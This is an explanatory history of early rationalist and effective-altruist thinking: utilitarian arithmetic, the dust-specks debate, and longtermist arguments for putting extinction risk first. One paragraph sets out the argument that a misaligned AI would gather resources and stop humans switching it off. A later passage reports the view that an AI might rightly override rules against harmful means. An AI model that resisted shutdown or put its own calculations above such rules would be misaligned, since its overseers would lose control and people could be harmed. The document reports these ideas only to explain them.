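# Effective altruism, utilitarian reasoning and AI risk in the early rationalist community

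## The people, forums and charities involved, 2000 to 2013

The rationalist community is a loose group of people interested in better reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). They gathered around the blog Overcoming Bias from 2006 and the forum LessWrong from 2009. Effective altruism (EA), which got its name in 2011, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with one's money or time. Many people belonged to both. They tended to approach moral questions by adding up benefits and harms, and some of them came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Most of the groups were tiny at the start, often a few friends with other jobs, and the same people were involved in several of them.

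### Utilitarianism, expected value and existential risk

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their consequences. A consequentialist deciding whether to break a promise compares what would follow from breaking it with what would follow from keeping it, and gives the promise no weight beyond that. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that counts everyone's welfare equally and adds it up, so that the best act is the one with the largest total. Not every consequentialist is a utilitarian. Someone could judge acts purely by their results and still hold that a benefit to the worst-off person matters more than an equal benefit to someone comfortable, which a utilitarian denies. (A utilitarian will often favour the poor anyway, because the same £100 does more for them.)

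People can seldom be sure what an act will lead to, so the arithmetic has to take in probabilities. The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed:

expected value = (probability of outcome 1 × value of outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × value of outcome 2) + …

According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord once estimated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24. At that price, a donor with £1,200 could pay for 50 cures. Suppose a research team needs the same £1,200 to finish its work, and has a 1 per cent chance of finding a treatment that cures 10,000 people and would otherwise find nothing. The expected value of funding the research is 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 cures. A donor who goes strictly by expected value would therefore fund the research, even though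 the money will probably achieve nothing. If the chance of success were 0.4 per cent, the expected value would be only 40 cures, and the same donor would pay for the blindness cures instead. The choice can therefore depend on a probability that nobody has measured.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The permanence of the loss distinguishes it from an ordinary catastrophe. A plague that killed a tenth of all people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that killed no one might be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever overthrow it.

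### The institutes: AI and human survival

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. The founders wanted smarter-than-human AI to arrive sooner. In an early notice to donors, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity", meaning the arrival of intelligence greater than human. To do this, it planned to build a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite itself, using each improvement to make the next.

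In 2013 the charity took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to its official history, Yudkowsky concluded between 2000 and 2003 that getting such an AI to share human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. (Its staff now call for a complete stop to AI development until someone has solved it.) Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon did research at the institute in these years. Salamon later ran the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley charity that teaches courses in reasoning.

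People in this circle saw AI as an existential risk for roughly the following reasons. Humans dominate other animals through intelligence rather than strength. An AI that could improve its own design might far surpass human ability, perhaps quickly. Intelligence alone would not make it care about people. It would pursue whatever goals its builders had given it, and nobody knew how to write down human values completely enough for a machine to act on them. An AI with slightly wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal, and a capable enough AI would succeed. Humanity might then have no second chance. Yudkowsky used the name Friendly AI for a superintelligent AI that reliably preserves what humans value. He thought someone had to work out how to build one before anyone built a superintelligence that did not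 preserve those values.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study very large questions about humanity's prospects. The entrepreneur James Martin gave the university more than £70 million that year, and a small part of the gift paid for the institute (Asterisk, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*). FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by its researcher Anders Sandberg (2024), says the director and three salaried researchers spent much of the first few years on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because they could get grants for it. They also held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, where Yudkowsky spoke. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became its own book, *Superintelligence* (2014). By then FHI had held its first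 conference on AI, in January 2011, and had hired two technical researchers on AI safety.

### The blogs and forums

Overcoming Bias started in November 2006 as a group blog, and Sandberg counts it among FHI's efforts to reach the public. It had a few dozen authors, but most of the posts were by Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of FHI. According to the blog's *About* page, its theme was how to "move our beliefs closer to reality" despite habits such as overconfidence and wishful thinking.

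In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone who registered could post. The EA Forum dates the site's founding slightly later, to early March. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, his old posts supplied the first material. Organised by theme, they became known as the Sequences, which newcomers read as a kind of textbook. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog, and took on Shulman and two others as co-bloggers in 2012. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a future benevolent AI might punish people who knew of existential risk and gave too little. Readers later called it the Basilisk.

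Felicifia was smaller and more openly philosophical. Seth Baum set it up as a group blog for utilitarians in late 2006 or early 2007, and Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper replaced it with a discussion forum in 2008. The name comes from the "felicific calculus", a method for measuring pleasure and pain devised by Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism. One organiser, in a list of suggestions now in *Felicifia taglines*, wanted to welcome "Consequentialists of all varieties" and thought the forum was mainly for people with utilitarian sympathies to discuss whatever they liked. Topics included the suffering of wild animals, whether to give now or later, and "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. Ord and Shulman both wrote there, according to the EA Forum's *Felicifia*.

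### The charities

GiveWell began with eight friends who worked in finance and were trying, in their spare time, to decide where to donate. They found that charities published little about whether their work succeeded, and private foundations refused to share what they knew. In 2007, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*, two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and began working on the search full-time. They looked for evidence that a programme worked and an estimate of what it cost to help one person, and they published their findings for any donor to use. GiveWell had nothing to do with AI at first, but Karnofsky later became an important critic of work on AI risk, and later still an important funder of it.

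Ord came to giving through philosophy. Peter Singer had argued in 1972 that a person who would ruin a good suit to pull a drowning child from a pond ought also to give up luxuries to save children far away. Ord recalled on Felicifia in September 2007 that fellow students used to answer this sort of view by asking why, in that case, one shouldn't give all one's money to people starving in Africa. They meant to show that the view was absurd, but Ord gradually decided that the suggestion was reasonable. He calculated that a professor who kept living like a student could pay to cure about 42,000 people of blindness over a career. At £24 a cure, that would cost roughly £1 million.

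Ord launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 with his wife, Bernadette Young, who was then training as a physician, and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. Members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to charities they judge effective. The organisation had 23 members at its launch, according to Giving What We Can (2019). Within a year it had 64, who had together pledged $21 million according to Giving What We Can's *Our history*, or about $330,000 each.

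MacAskill and Ben Todd then applied the same thinking to careers. Their organisation, 80,000 Hours, is named after the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. They first called it High Impact Careers, and early on they recommended earning to give far more than they did later. Sources differ on when it started. MacAskill has written of a soft launch in February 2011, the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* gives July, and MacAskill's website gives October.

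By August 2011 the people running Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to hire staff, and for that they needed a single legal charity covering both. They had to name the charity and also the kind of person they hoped to attract, then called a "super-hardcore do-gooder". *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (MacAskill, 2014), which draws on old emails, reports that seventeen people took part in the vote, including Ord, Todd and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. The ballot of 5 December 2011 included Effective Utilitarian Community and Rational Altruist Community, but Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly. MacAskill's chapter *The Definition of Effective Altruism* dates the decision to 3 December. MacAskill had pushed for the winning phrase, but he expected the centre to have no public presence and thought the idea too abstract to catch on.

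Readers of MacAskill's account found earlier uses of the words. Yudkowsky had written of an "effective altruist" in 2007, and a page headed "EffectiveAltruism", from January 2003, was on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and the use of technology to remake human beings. Yudkowsky declined credit for coining the term.

The decision to avoid the word "utilitarian" had some basis. MacAskill has since argued for a definition of effective altruism that people with many different moral views could endorse, and neither the 10 per cent pledge nor GiveWell's research requires a donor to be a utilitarian. Even so, many of the founders leaned towards utilitarianism, and in an October 2011 email MacAskill called their circle the "utilitarianesque community". Beckstead extended the argument to the far future in his 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping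 the Far Future*. That year, staff from the Oxford charities, GiveWell and MIRI spent a week together at the first EA Summit in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Singer and Karnofsky gave keynote talks.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute |
| 2000–2003 | Yudkowsky turns from speeding up AI to making it safe |
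| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias begins, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as main authors |
| Late 2006 to early 2007 | Baum opens the first version of Felicifia |
| 2007 | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld start GiveWell as a full-time project |
| 2008 | FHI holds its conference on global catastrophic risks; Carey and Cooper relaunch Felicifia |
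| February 2009 | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong |
| November 2009 | Ord, MacAskill and Young launch Giving What We Can |
| July 2010 | Roko posts the Basilisk argument on LessWrong |
| January 2011 | FHI holds its first conference on AI |
| 2011 | MacAskill and Todd found 80,000 Hours |
| December 2011 | Seventeen people choose the name Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI; Beckstead publishes his thesis; the first EA Summit takes place |

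## The moral arithmetic taught on LessWrong

Most of the ethics in the Sequences dates from 2007 and 2008, when Yudkowsky was posting almost every day on Overcoming Bias. He usually started from an experiment rather than a moral theory. The experiment showed that people's feelings did not scale with the numbers involved, and he asked readers to base their judgments on the numbers instead.

### Scope insensitivity

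In May 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a survey about migrating birds that drown in open ponds of oil. Researchers asked three groups of people what they would pay to prevent this. One group heard that the money would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, meaning that the size of a problem has little effect on how much people will give to solve it.

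Yudkowsky took two explanations from the research literature. People may picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. Or they may be paying for a sense of having done their duty, which costs the same however many birds there are. (He later advised readers to buy that feeling and actual good results separately.)

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Each person saw only one number, so nobody said that 2,000 birds were worth about as much as 200,000, and people who see both options tend to give size more weight. Few could have raised their offers in proportion anyway, since someone who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000.

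The researchers drew a conclusion about surveys, not about morality. Exxon had paid for the work after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when surveys of this kind were helping to set the size of damage claims. *Experimental Contingent Values for Reducing Environmental Damage from Oil Spills*, which reports a companion experiment, concludes that such surveys are too unreliable to measure what nature is worth to people who never use it. The economist Richard Carson disagreed. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, he noted that William Desvousges, who led the bird study, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had both testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Carson found more than thirty tests that compared separate groups, and in many of them people did offer more money for a larger benefit.

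In another of Yudkowsky's examples, researchers multiplied the risk of death from drinking water by 600, but people offered only four times as much to remove it, $15.23 instead of $3.78. A plan to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees won far more support when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000, although some people may have taken the higher success rate as a sign of a better plan. Yudkowsky's *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (January 2008) describes the result that is hardest to explain away. Two Israeli psychologists asked for contributions to a costly treatment, either for a group of eight sick children or for one child from the group. The sum needed was the same, yet people gave far more to the one child, which a limited budget can't explain. Yudkowsky concluded that the brain "doesn't goddamn multiply".

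Yudkowsky thought people should multiply anyway, especially when lives were at stake. In another May 2007 post, he imagined a philanthropist who spends $10 million on curing a disease that afflicts a hundred people, when the same money has an equal chance of curing one that kills 10,000. Saving a hundred people might feel just as good as saving 10,000. He compared the philanthropist to someone who drags one child off a railway line and then calmly sips a drink as the train reaches a second child.

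### A certain rescue or a gamble

"Circular Altruism", also from January 2008, applies the same thinking to probabilities. Something is killing people, and there are resources for only one of two plans. The options also appear in *Feeling Moral*, the version of the post in Yudkowsky's collected essays. He described them first by how many people live and then by how many die:

| | Certain plan | Gamble |
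|---|---|---|
| In lives saved | 400 people live | 90% chance that 500 live, 10% chance that none do |
| In deaths | 100 people die | 90% chance that nobody dies, 10% chance that 500 do |
| Expected result | 400 saved, 100 dead | 450 saved, 50 dead |

He wrote that most people choose the certain plan when given the first description and the gamble when given the second. He cited no survey, though the claim fits the framing effects that Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous. He called the certain plan foolish because the gamble saves 50 more people on average, and he thought the comfort of certainty mattered very little compared with a human life. "Just shut up and multiply," he told readers, adapting a physicists' joke about calculating instead of philosophising.

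Anyone who switches plans when only the description changes is confused, since the facts are the same. But a person who chooses the certain plan both times is consistent, and may think that saving the first 400 people matters more than saving the last 100. Yudkowsky ruled this out by assuming that each life saved is worth as much as the one before. His case against the certain plan depends on that assumption, since choosing the plan involves no contradiction. Readers soon pointed out that the assumption looks wrong if the 500 are the last people on Earth, because 400 survivors could rebuild humanity and zero survivors could not.

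Others doubted the 90 per cent figure. The gamble is better only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent, and in practice somebody has to guess that chance. Feelings can also push people into gambling too readily. Yudkowsky imagined a speaker who, on hearing the second description, says everyone should share the risk even at a 75 per cent chance of success. That gamble would save 375 people on average, fewer than the 400 saved by the certain plan.

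Some commenters would have taken the gamble if they faced the choice repeatedly, but not if they faced it only once. Over a hundred rounds, the gamble would save about 45,000 people, compared with 40,000 for the certain option, and it would come out ahead more than 99 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky replied in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* that the long run and the single case must have the same answer, and that one-off choices by many different people add up to a long run. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On expected utility, part 2*, later defended gambling even in a single case. He prefers a coin toss that saves five people on heads to saving one person for certain. The long-run argument works well for most charitable giving, where each choice is one of many of about the same size, but it is less helpful for a choice so large that nothing later could make up for losing.

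### Torture vs. Dust Specks

In October 2007 Yudkowsky asked his readers whether it would be better for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. He chose the speck, which irritates the eye for a fraction of a second, as the least bad thing that could happen to a person, and the torture as a very bad thing. He ruled out side effects, such as a speck causing a car crash.

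The number is in a notation devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3^3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 3s that is 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall

A tower of only four 3s is already a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

Yudkowsky wrote that the answer was obvious but did not say what it was. Most commenters chose the specks. Robin Hanson chose the torture, and Yudkowsky then agreed, attributing the popular answer mainly to scope insensitivity.

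The case for torture depends on adding up harms to different people. Suppose one speck has a small badness b and the torture a badness T. If harms add, N specks are worse than the torture when N × b is greater than T. One reader estimated the number of specks needed by assuming ten moments of awareness a second and making each moment of torture 524,288 times as bad as a speck. Fifty years of torture is then as bad as about 8 × 10^15 specks, or roughly a million for everyone now alive. Even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of trillions, 3^^^3 would still be vastly larger. Yudkowsky told a reader, "I used a number large enough to make math unnecessary," in the comments on *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*.

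The total harm from the specks can grow past any limit even if each one counts for less than the one before. This would happen if the nth speck counted 1/n as much as the first. The total stays bounded only if the weight of extra specks shrinks faster than that. If the nth speck counted 1/n² as much as the first, all of them together would never be more than about 1.64 times as bad as one.

A reader using the name Recovering Irrationalist found an argument for the torture that assumes no formula at all. Yudkowsky thought it much stronger than the arguments he would have given, and he used it in "Circular Altruism", with a googolplex of people instead of 3^^^3. (A googol is 10^100, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol.)

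Nearly everyone would say that torturing a googol people for fifty years less one second is worse than torturing one person for the full fifty years. Torturing a googol times as many people for one second less again seems worse still. About 1.6 billion such steps reduce the torture to a single second, and further steps can make the pain milder until only a speck remains. A googolplex is more than large enough for all these steps, because the number of victims after the first 1.6 billion has about 160 billion digits, while a googolplex has a googol digits.

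Someone who accepts every step must conclude that the specks are worse, provided that "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if C is worse than B and B is worse than A, then C is worse than A. Someone who accepts every step but still chooses the specks has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compared this to driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, which may be fun but makes no progress. Such a person could also lose money indefinitely by paying a small fee for each swap around the circle and ending up where they began. Paul Gowder, Yudkowsky's most persistent critic in the thread, was willing to doubt that moral judgments are transitive. Most people who choose the specks would probably rather reject one of the steps, in which case they have to identify which one.

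### Objections to adding up the specks

Many readers counted a dust speck as zero harm. Yudkowsky answered that he had picked it as the smallest thing that was still bad, and that anyone who disagreed could substitute a stubbed toe. He also asked whether they would pay a penny to prevent all 3^^^3 specks. Some said yes, which is hard to reconcile with counting a speck as zero, though one explained that the penny would be insurance against side effects.

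A more careful objection is that every speck is bad but the total levels off. One commenter wrote out a formula for this, with t for the number of people tortured and s for the number with specks:

badness = 10 × t/(t + 1) + s/(s + 1)

More specks always make things worse, but all of them together never add more than 1, while the first torture adds 5. The formula is consistent, so a person can refuse to choose the torture without being inconsistent. It is still hard to believe, because if 999 people are already being tortured, torturing one more adds about 0.00001, while the first speck in anyone's eye adds 0.5. Counting every torture in full and letting only the specks level off would fix this, but then somewhere between torture and specks, one harm must count in full while a barely milder one does not. The chain of small steps was meant to make that look absurd.

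Yudkowsky also thought levelling off was wrong in itself. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, his reply to Gowder, he argued that the value of saving a life doesn't depend on how many other people are alive on the far side of the planet. Three lives are "one and one and one". But if the badness of specks levels off, one person's speck matters less when more strangers have one.

Other readers thought torture and specks were different kinds of harm. Ben Jones complained that Yudkowsky was asking how many biscuits equal one steak, then accusing anyone who answered "there is no number" of scope insensitivity. Another commenter imagined an iron bar that springs back from any force below 100 newtons. Pushing five billion such bars with 90 newtons damages none of them, but pushing one with 110 newtons bends it permanently. Torture can ruin a life in this way, unlike a speck in the eye.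 The example usefully shows that a threshold need not be mysterious, but it doesn't show where in fifty years of torture the threshold falls.

Yudkowsky conceded "the defensibility of the position" that some harms belong to a separate tier, but he didn't accept it. A reader pointed out that a sharp line between tiers would make it better for a trillion people to suffer pain just below the line for a trillion years than for one person to suffer pain just above it for one year. Yudkowsky added that the lower tier would never affect any decision. He borrowed an observation from the computer scientist Peter Norvig about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose First Law forbids harm to humans. If that law had absolute priority, some tiny chance of harm would settle every choice, and the robots would never show any sign of their other laws. People, by contrast, will drive an extra mile to save $10,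 at some small risk of death. A believer in tiers can reply that some risks are too small to count, but that means giving up strict expected value.

The objection philosophers have developed most concerns who bears the harm. Gowder noted that slapping a hundred people once each is not like slapping one person a hundred times, because only the second is a beating. John Rawls had made the general point in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that a person can sensibly accept pain now for a larger benefit later, because the same person gets both, but that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons. Steuwer, in *One by one*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, argues for considering each person's point of view separately, and is sceptical of adding up claims across people. On that approach, the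 torture victim has a far stronger complaint than any single person with a speck. A reader commenting on *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, a defence of the torture answer by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), objected that a trillion specks in different eyes are "a trillion isolated events".

Some of Yudkowsky's readers proposed a vote, expecting almost all of the 3^^^3 people to accept a speck to spare a stranger fifty years of torture. Another reader replied that even if a googolplex of people were each willing to undergo 25 years of torture to spare one person 50, it would be terrible to let them all do it, so each person's willingness to suffer can't settle whether the whole group should.

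Probably the best argument for torture in the thread takes each person's own point of view, as the objection demands. If nobody knows who the victim will be, everyone faces a choice between a speck for certain and one chance in 3^^^3 of torture. People routinely accept far greater risks for smaller benefits. One commenter suggested that even an extra blink raises the chance of being captured by a sadist by more than one in 3^^^3. So each person, thinking only of themselves, should prefer the torture option. The obvious reply is that somebody will certainly be tortured, and that person is no better off because the risk to each individual was small. Philosophers have met the same difficulty with the "veil of ignorance", Rawls's device of choosing rules without knowing who one will be, and Steuwer asks how far the device can be reconciled with the separateness of persons.

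In *Separate people have independent value*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell responds to the objection that adding up harms fails to respect separate people. He argues that only those who add up harms fully respect them, because only they hold that torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one to death. That seems right when the harms are equal, but it doesn't settle the dust specks case, since one can count every torture victim in full and still deny that trivial harms ever add up to something as bad as torture.

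### Many values and fixed rules

Yudkowsky disagreed with Jeremy Bentham and other classical utilitarians, who held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things good in themselves. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* he wrote that music means more than the happiness it causes, and that he would rather people composed it than machines without feelings, so that someone would have the joy of composing. He accepted that its value might be more complicated still. This complexity was one reason he expected Friendly AI to be hard to build.

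Nor did he claim to have derived his ethics from pure logic. Gowder had complained that utilitarianism rests on intuitions just as much as the refusal to torture does. Yudkowsky agreed that there is nothing else to argue from, and said that the task was to use the intuitions that survive reflection to correct the others. Since "utilitarianism" can mean many things, he listed seven of them and marked which he accepted:

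| Possible meaning of "utilitarianism" | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| Good consequences strictly determine which actions are right | Unsure about the wording |
| Praise depends on a justified expectation of good consequences | True, he supposed, but nobody should worry about earning praise |
| A 50% chance of something bad should weigh half as much as a certainty | Yes |
| Virtuous actions always maximise expected utility under some utility function | No |
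| Two harmful events are worse than one | Yes |
| Two separate harms, to different people, are exactly twice as bad as one | Yes |
| Some tiny probability of a terrible harm is preferable to a certain mild one | Yes |

He thus allowed the value of a single event to be as complicated as anyone liked, but wanted the multiplication to be simple. One reader was surprised that someone who thought human values so complex would settle a question about torture with such a simple sum. The two views are compatible but in tension, because fairness is one of the many things people value, and it depends on how harms are distributed, which a total leaves out. Several commenters chose the specks for this reason.

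Yudkowsky also told readers not to murder or steal, even when their calculations favored it. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (October 2008), he argued that evolution has shaped revolutionaries to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves, as their successful ancestors did. In this sense, he argued, the human brain is "corrupted hardware", so the feeling that seizing power would be altruistic is poor evidence that it would be. His paradoxical-sounding remedy was that people who care about the tribe should refuse to cheat their way into power, even when cheating would help the tribe.

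Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to the familiar case in which pushing one person in front of a train will save five. One could object that a human being should refuse, because no one can be as certain of the facts as the philosopher stipulates. Yudkowsky thought this evaded the question, since life does sometimes force such choices, and every legal system in effect involves a choice about how many innocent people to jail in order to catch the guilty. He still said that he did not push people in front of trains or rob banks to fund his altruistic projects. He thought the rule against using bad means was itself justified by its consequences, as a precaution for minds that can't trust their own judgment, and that a well-designed AI without this human weakness might be right to push.

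The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare had distinguished everyday moral rules from the calculations of an ideal reasoner he called an archangel, and one commenter remarked that Yudkowsky had put a Friendly AI in the archangel's place. Yudkowsky's position on this point was close to the utilitarian tradition, which has long allowed for rules. Another commenter asked whether power corrupts only because of human evolution, or whether competition would corrupt AIs too. In November 2022, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, several writers on the EA Forum linked to the post, one in an article arguing that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable.

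This advice to trust a rule over one's arithmetic is in some tension with "shut up and multiply", the advice to trust arithmetic over one's feelings. Yudkowsky's examples suggest using arithmetic to choose between honest ways of helping, such as two treatments or two charities, and following rules when the calculation favours power for the person doing it or harm to somebody who stands in the way. The posts give little guidance on the many cases in between.

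### Three claims in one slogan

People who repeated "shut up and multiply" could mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

They could mean that people should compare quantities and notice that 200,000 is more than 2,000. The experiments on scope insensitivity support only this claim, which requires very little moral theory. Someone who believes in strict duties and would never torture anyone for any purpose can still prefer the charity that saves more people for the same money.

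They could also mean that people should add up welfare across everyone affected, so that enough small harms outweigh any large one. The torture answer depends on this claim or something close to it, such as the chain of small steps. Experiments about helping birds or sick children can't establish the claim, because someone who refuses to add up the specks may still understand the numbers. The theorems about consistent choice don't establish it either. Under those theorems, people should maximise the expected value of something, but it need not be the sum of everyone's welfare.

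Or they could mean that people should maximise expected value without limit, however small the probability and however large the stakes. The choice between saving 400 lives and a 90 per cent chance of saving 500 gives little support for this, since many people would take that gamble and refuse one with a one in a billion chance of success. A person can even add up welfare exactly as Yudkowsky did and still prefer a safe total to a risky one. In the same month as the dust specks, Yudkowsky described a case he called Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates the calculation. He was unwilling to act on the result.

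## From counting future lives to putting extinction risk first

In Yudkowsky's examples, the birds, refugees and sick children already existed, and multiplying only meant taking their number into account. The argument for putting extinction risk first multiplies by the number of people who do not exist yet and never will if humanity dies out. This argument is older than LessWrong and came from academic philosophers.

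### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of a long book on ethics and personal identity, Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". By deaths alone, the first difference is far larger. The world then had about 4.8 billion people, so the smaller war would kill about 4.75 billion and the larger one only 48 million more.

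Parfit's reason was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken less than half a second. The 48 million survivors of the smaller war could have descendants for the rest of the day. (The comparison assumes that they would recover.)

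The conclusion had non-utilitarian support from the beginning. Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of future happiness. Other people think a mere sum of happiness has little value, and care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret the loss of future achievements, which Parfit expected to be the highest of all.

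### Astronomical waste

Parfit counted only future lives on Earth, but Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, included people who could live around other stars. He made two estimates of how many people the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, could support. One includes computer simulations of human minds, assuming they would have experiences like ours, and the other includes only biological humans.

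| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Each star could support | 10^42 computer operations a second, at 10^17 a person | 10^10 people |
| Potential lives per century | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Potential lives lost for each second of delay | about 10^29 | over 10^13 |

By these figures, if an invention brought the settlement of space forward by one second, at least ten trillion more people would get to live. Hardly any charity could do as much good, so a utilitarian might conclude that everyone should speed up technology.

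Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space sooner, and make it their first, second, third and fourth priorities. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nobody today could plausibly change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. If a settled universe would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of that time, and so would a rise of one percentage point in the chance that humanity never gets there. Bostrom therefore considered a one-point cut in existential risk worth a delay of more than ten million years.

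This argument settles the choice between speed and safety for someone who already cares about the total number of good lives. It gives no reason to think that anyone can cut the risk by a full percentage point. The paper also says little about AI, which Bostrom mentions only when he considers whether people alive today might live to see space colonized.

In a June 2007 blog post titled *Astronomical Waste*, Peter (2007) recommended Bostrom's paper as showing that philanthropy should go mainly to preventing extinction. The EA Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers usually use the phrase to mean the future that extinction would destroy, rather than its original meaning, the loss from reaching that future late.

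### The argument in numbers

Stripped of its astronomy, the argument has four premises:

1. If humanity survives, far more people could live in the future than are alive today.
2. An extra life worth living makes the world better, whenever somebody lives it.
3. People should choose the option with the highest expected value.
4. People alive today can lower the probability of extinction.

It also needs a small formula:

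expected gain = fall in the probability of extinction × value of the future

The premises do not yet put extinction risk first, because reducing it might still do less good than something else. The comparison depends partly on how many people are still to come. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) lists six estimates. In the smallest, humanity stays on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with ten billion lives a century, for a total of 10^14 future people. In the largest, digital minds fill the Milky Way and the total is 10^45.

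Suppose a programme costing $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. On the smallest estimate, it saves an expected 10^-6 × 10^14 lives, or 100 million. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with bednets against malaria at about $4,000, so the same money spent on bednets would save 250,000 lives. The programme saves 400 times as many, and it would still save more if it lowered the risk by only one in 300 million. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, though, and nobody knows how to measure the real figure for any programme of this kind.

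Jason Matheny, a health-policy researcher, had made such an estimate for asteroids. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), he supposed that a $20 billion defence system would halve a one in a million chance of an impact this century that would wipe out humanity. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, with ten billion people alive at a time. Even though such an impact was very unlikely, the system would save 8 billion years of life in expectation, at a cost of only $2.50 per year of life.

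### Beckstead's thesis and strong longtermism

Nick Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, set out the moral assumptions more carefully than anyone had before in this circle. Four of them carry most of the weight:

- **Period Independence:** what one stretch of history adds to the total doesn't depend on what happens in the others.
- **Additionality:** a stretch of history with good lives in it is better than an empty one.
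- **Temporal Impartiality:** the date makes no difference to the value.
- **Risk Neutrality:** a one in ten chance of some good is worth a tenth of that good.

Beckstead knew that many people would find the conclusion incredible. He argued that biases distort moral intuitions, especially about the far future, so people should give simple general principles more weight than usual. Yudkowsky had drawn much the same lesson from the example of the drowning birds. Beckstead was franker about the drawbacks, admitting that his assumptions imply a fanatical attitude to tiny probabilities and that he had no solution.

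Beckstead's goal was also wider than Bostrom's. He wanted to improve the whole path along which humanity's descendants develop, which includes preventing extinction and making a surviving civilisation better. *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an early plan for his thesis, ranks existential risk as the top priority only under certain answers to the ethical questions. If those answers are significantly relaxed, he wrote, causes such as world health become more pressing.

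By July 2013, Beckstead had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, and had just joined Bostrom's institute (Luke Muehlhauser, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, interview published by MIRI, 2013).

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger version, on which those effects are the most important feature of what people do today. They define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, such as a century from now. Their claim is about the most important decisions, which they take to be how a society or a donor should spend money and how a person should choose a career. They claim that in these decisions, every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good after that date than before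 it.

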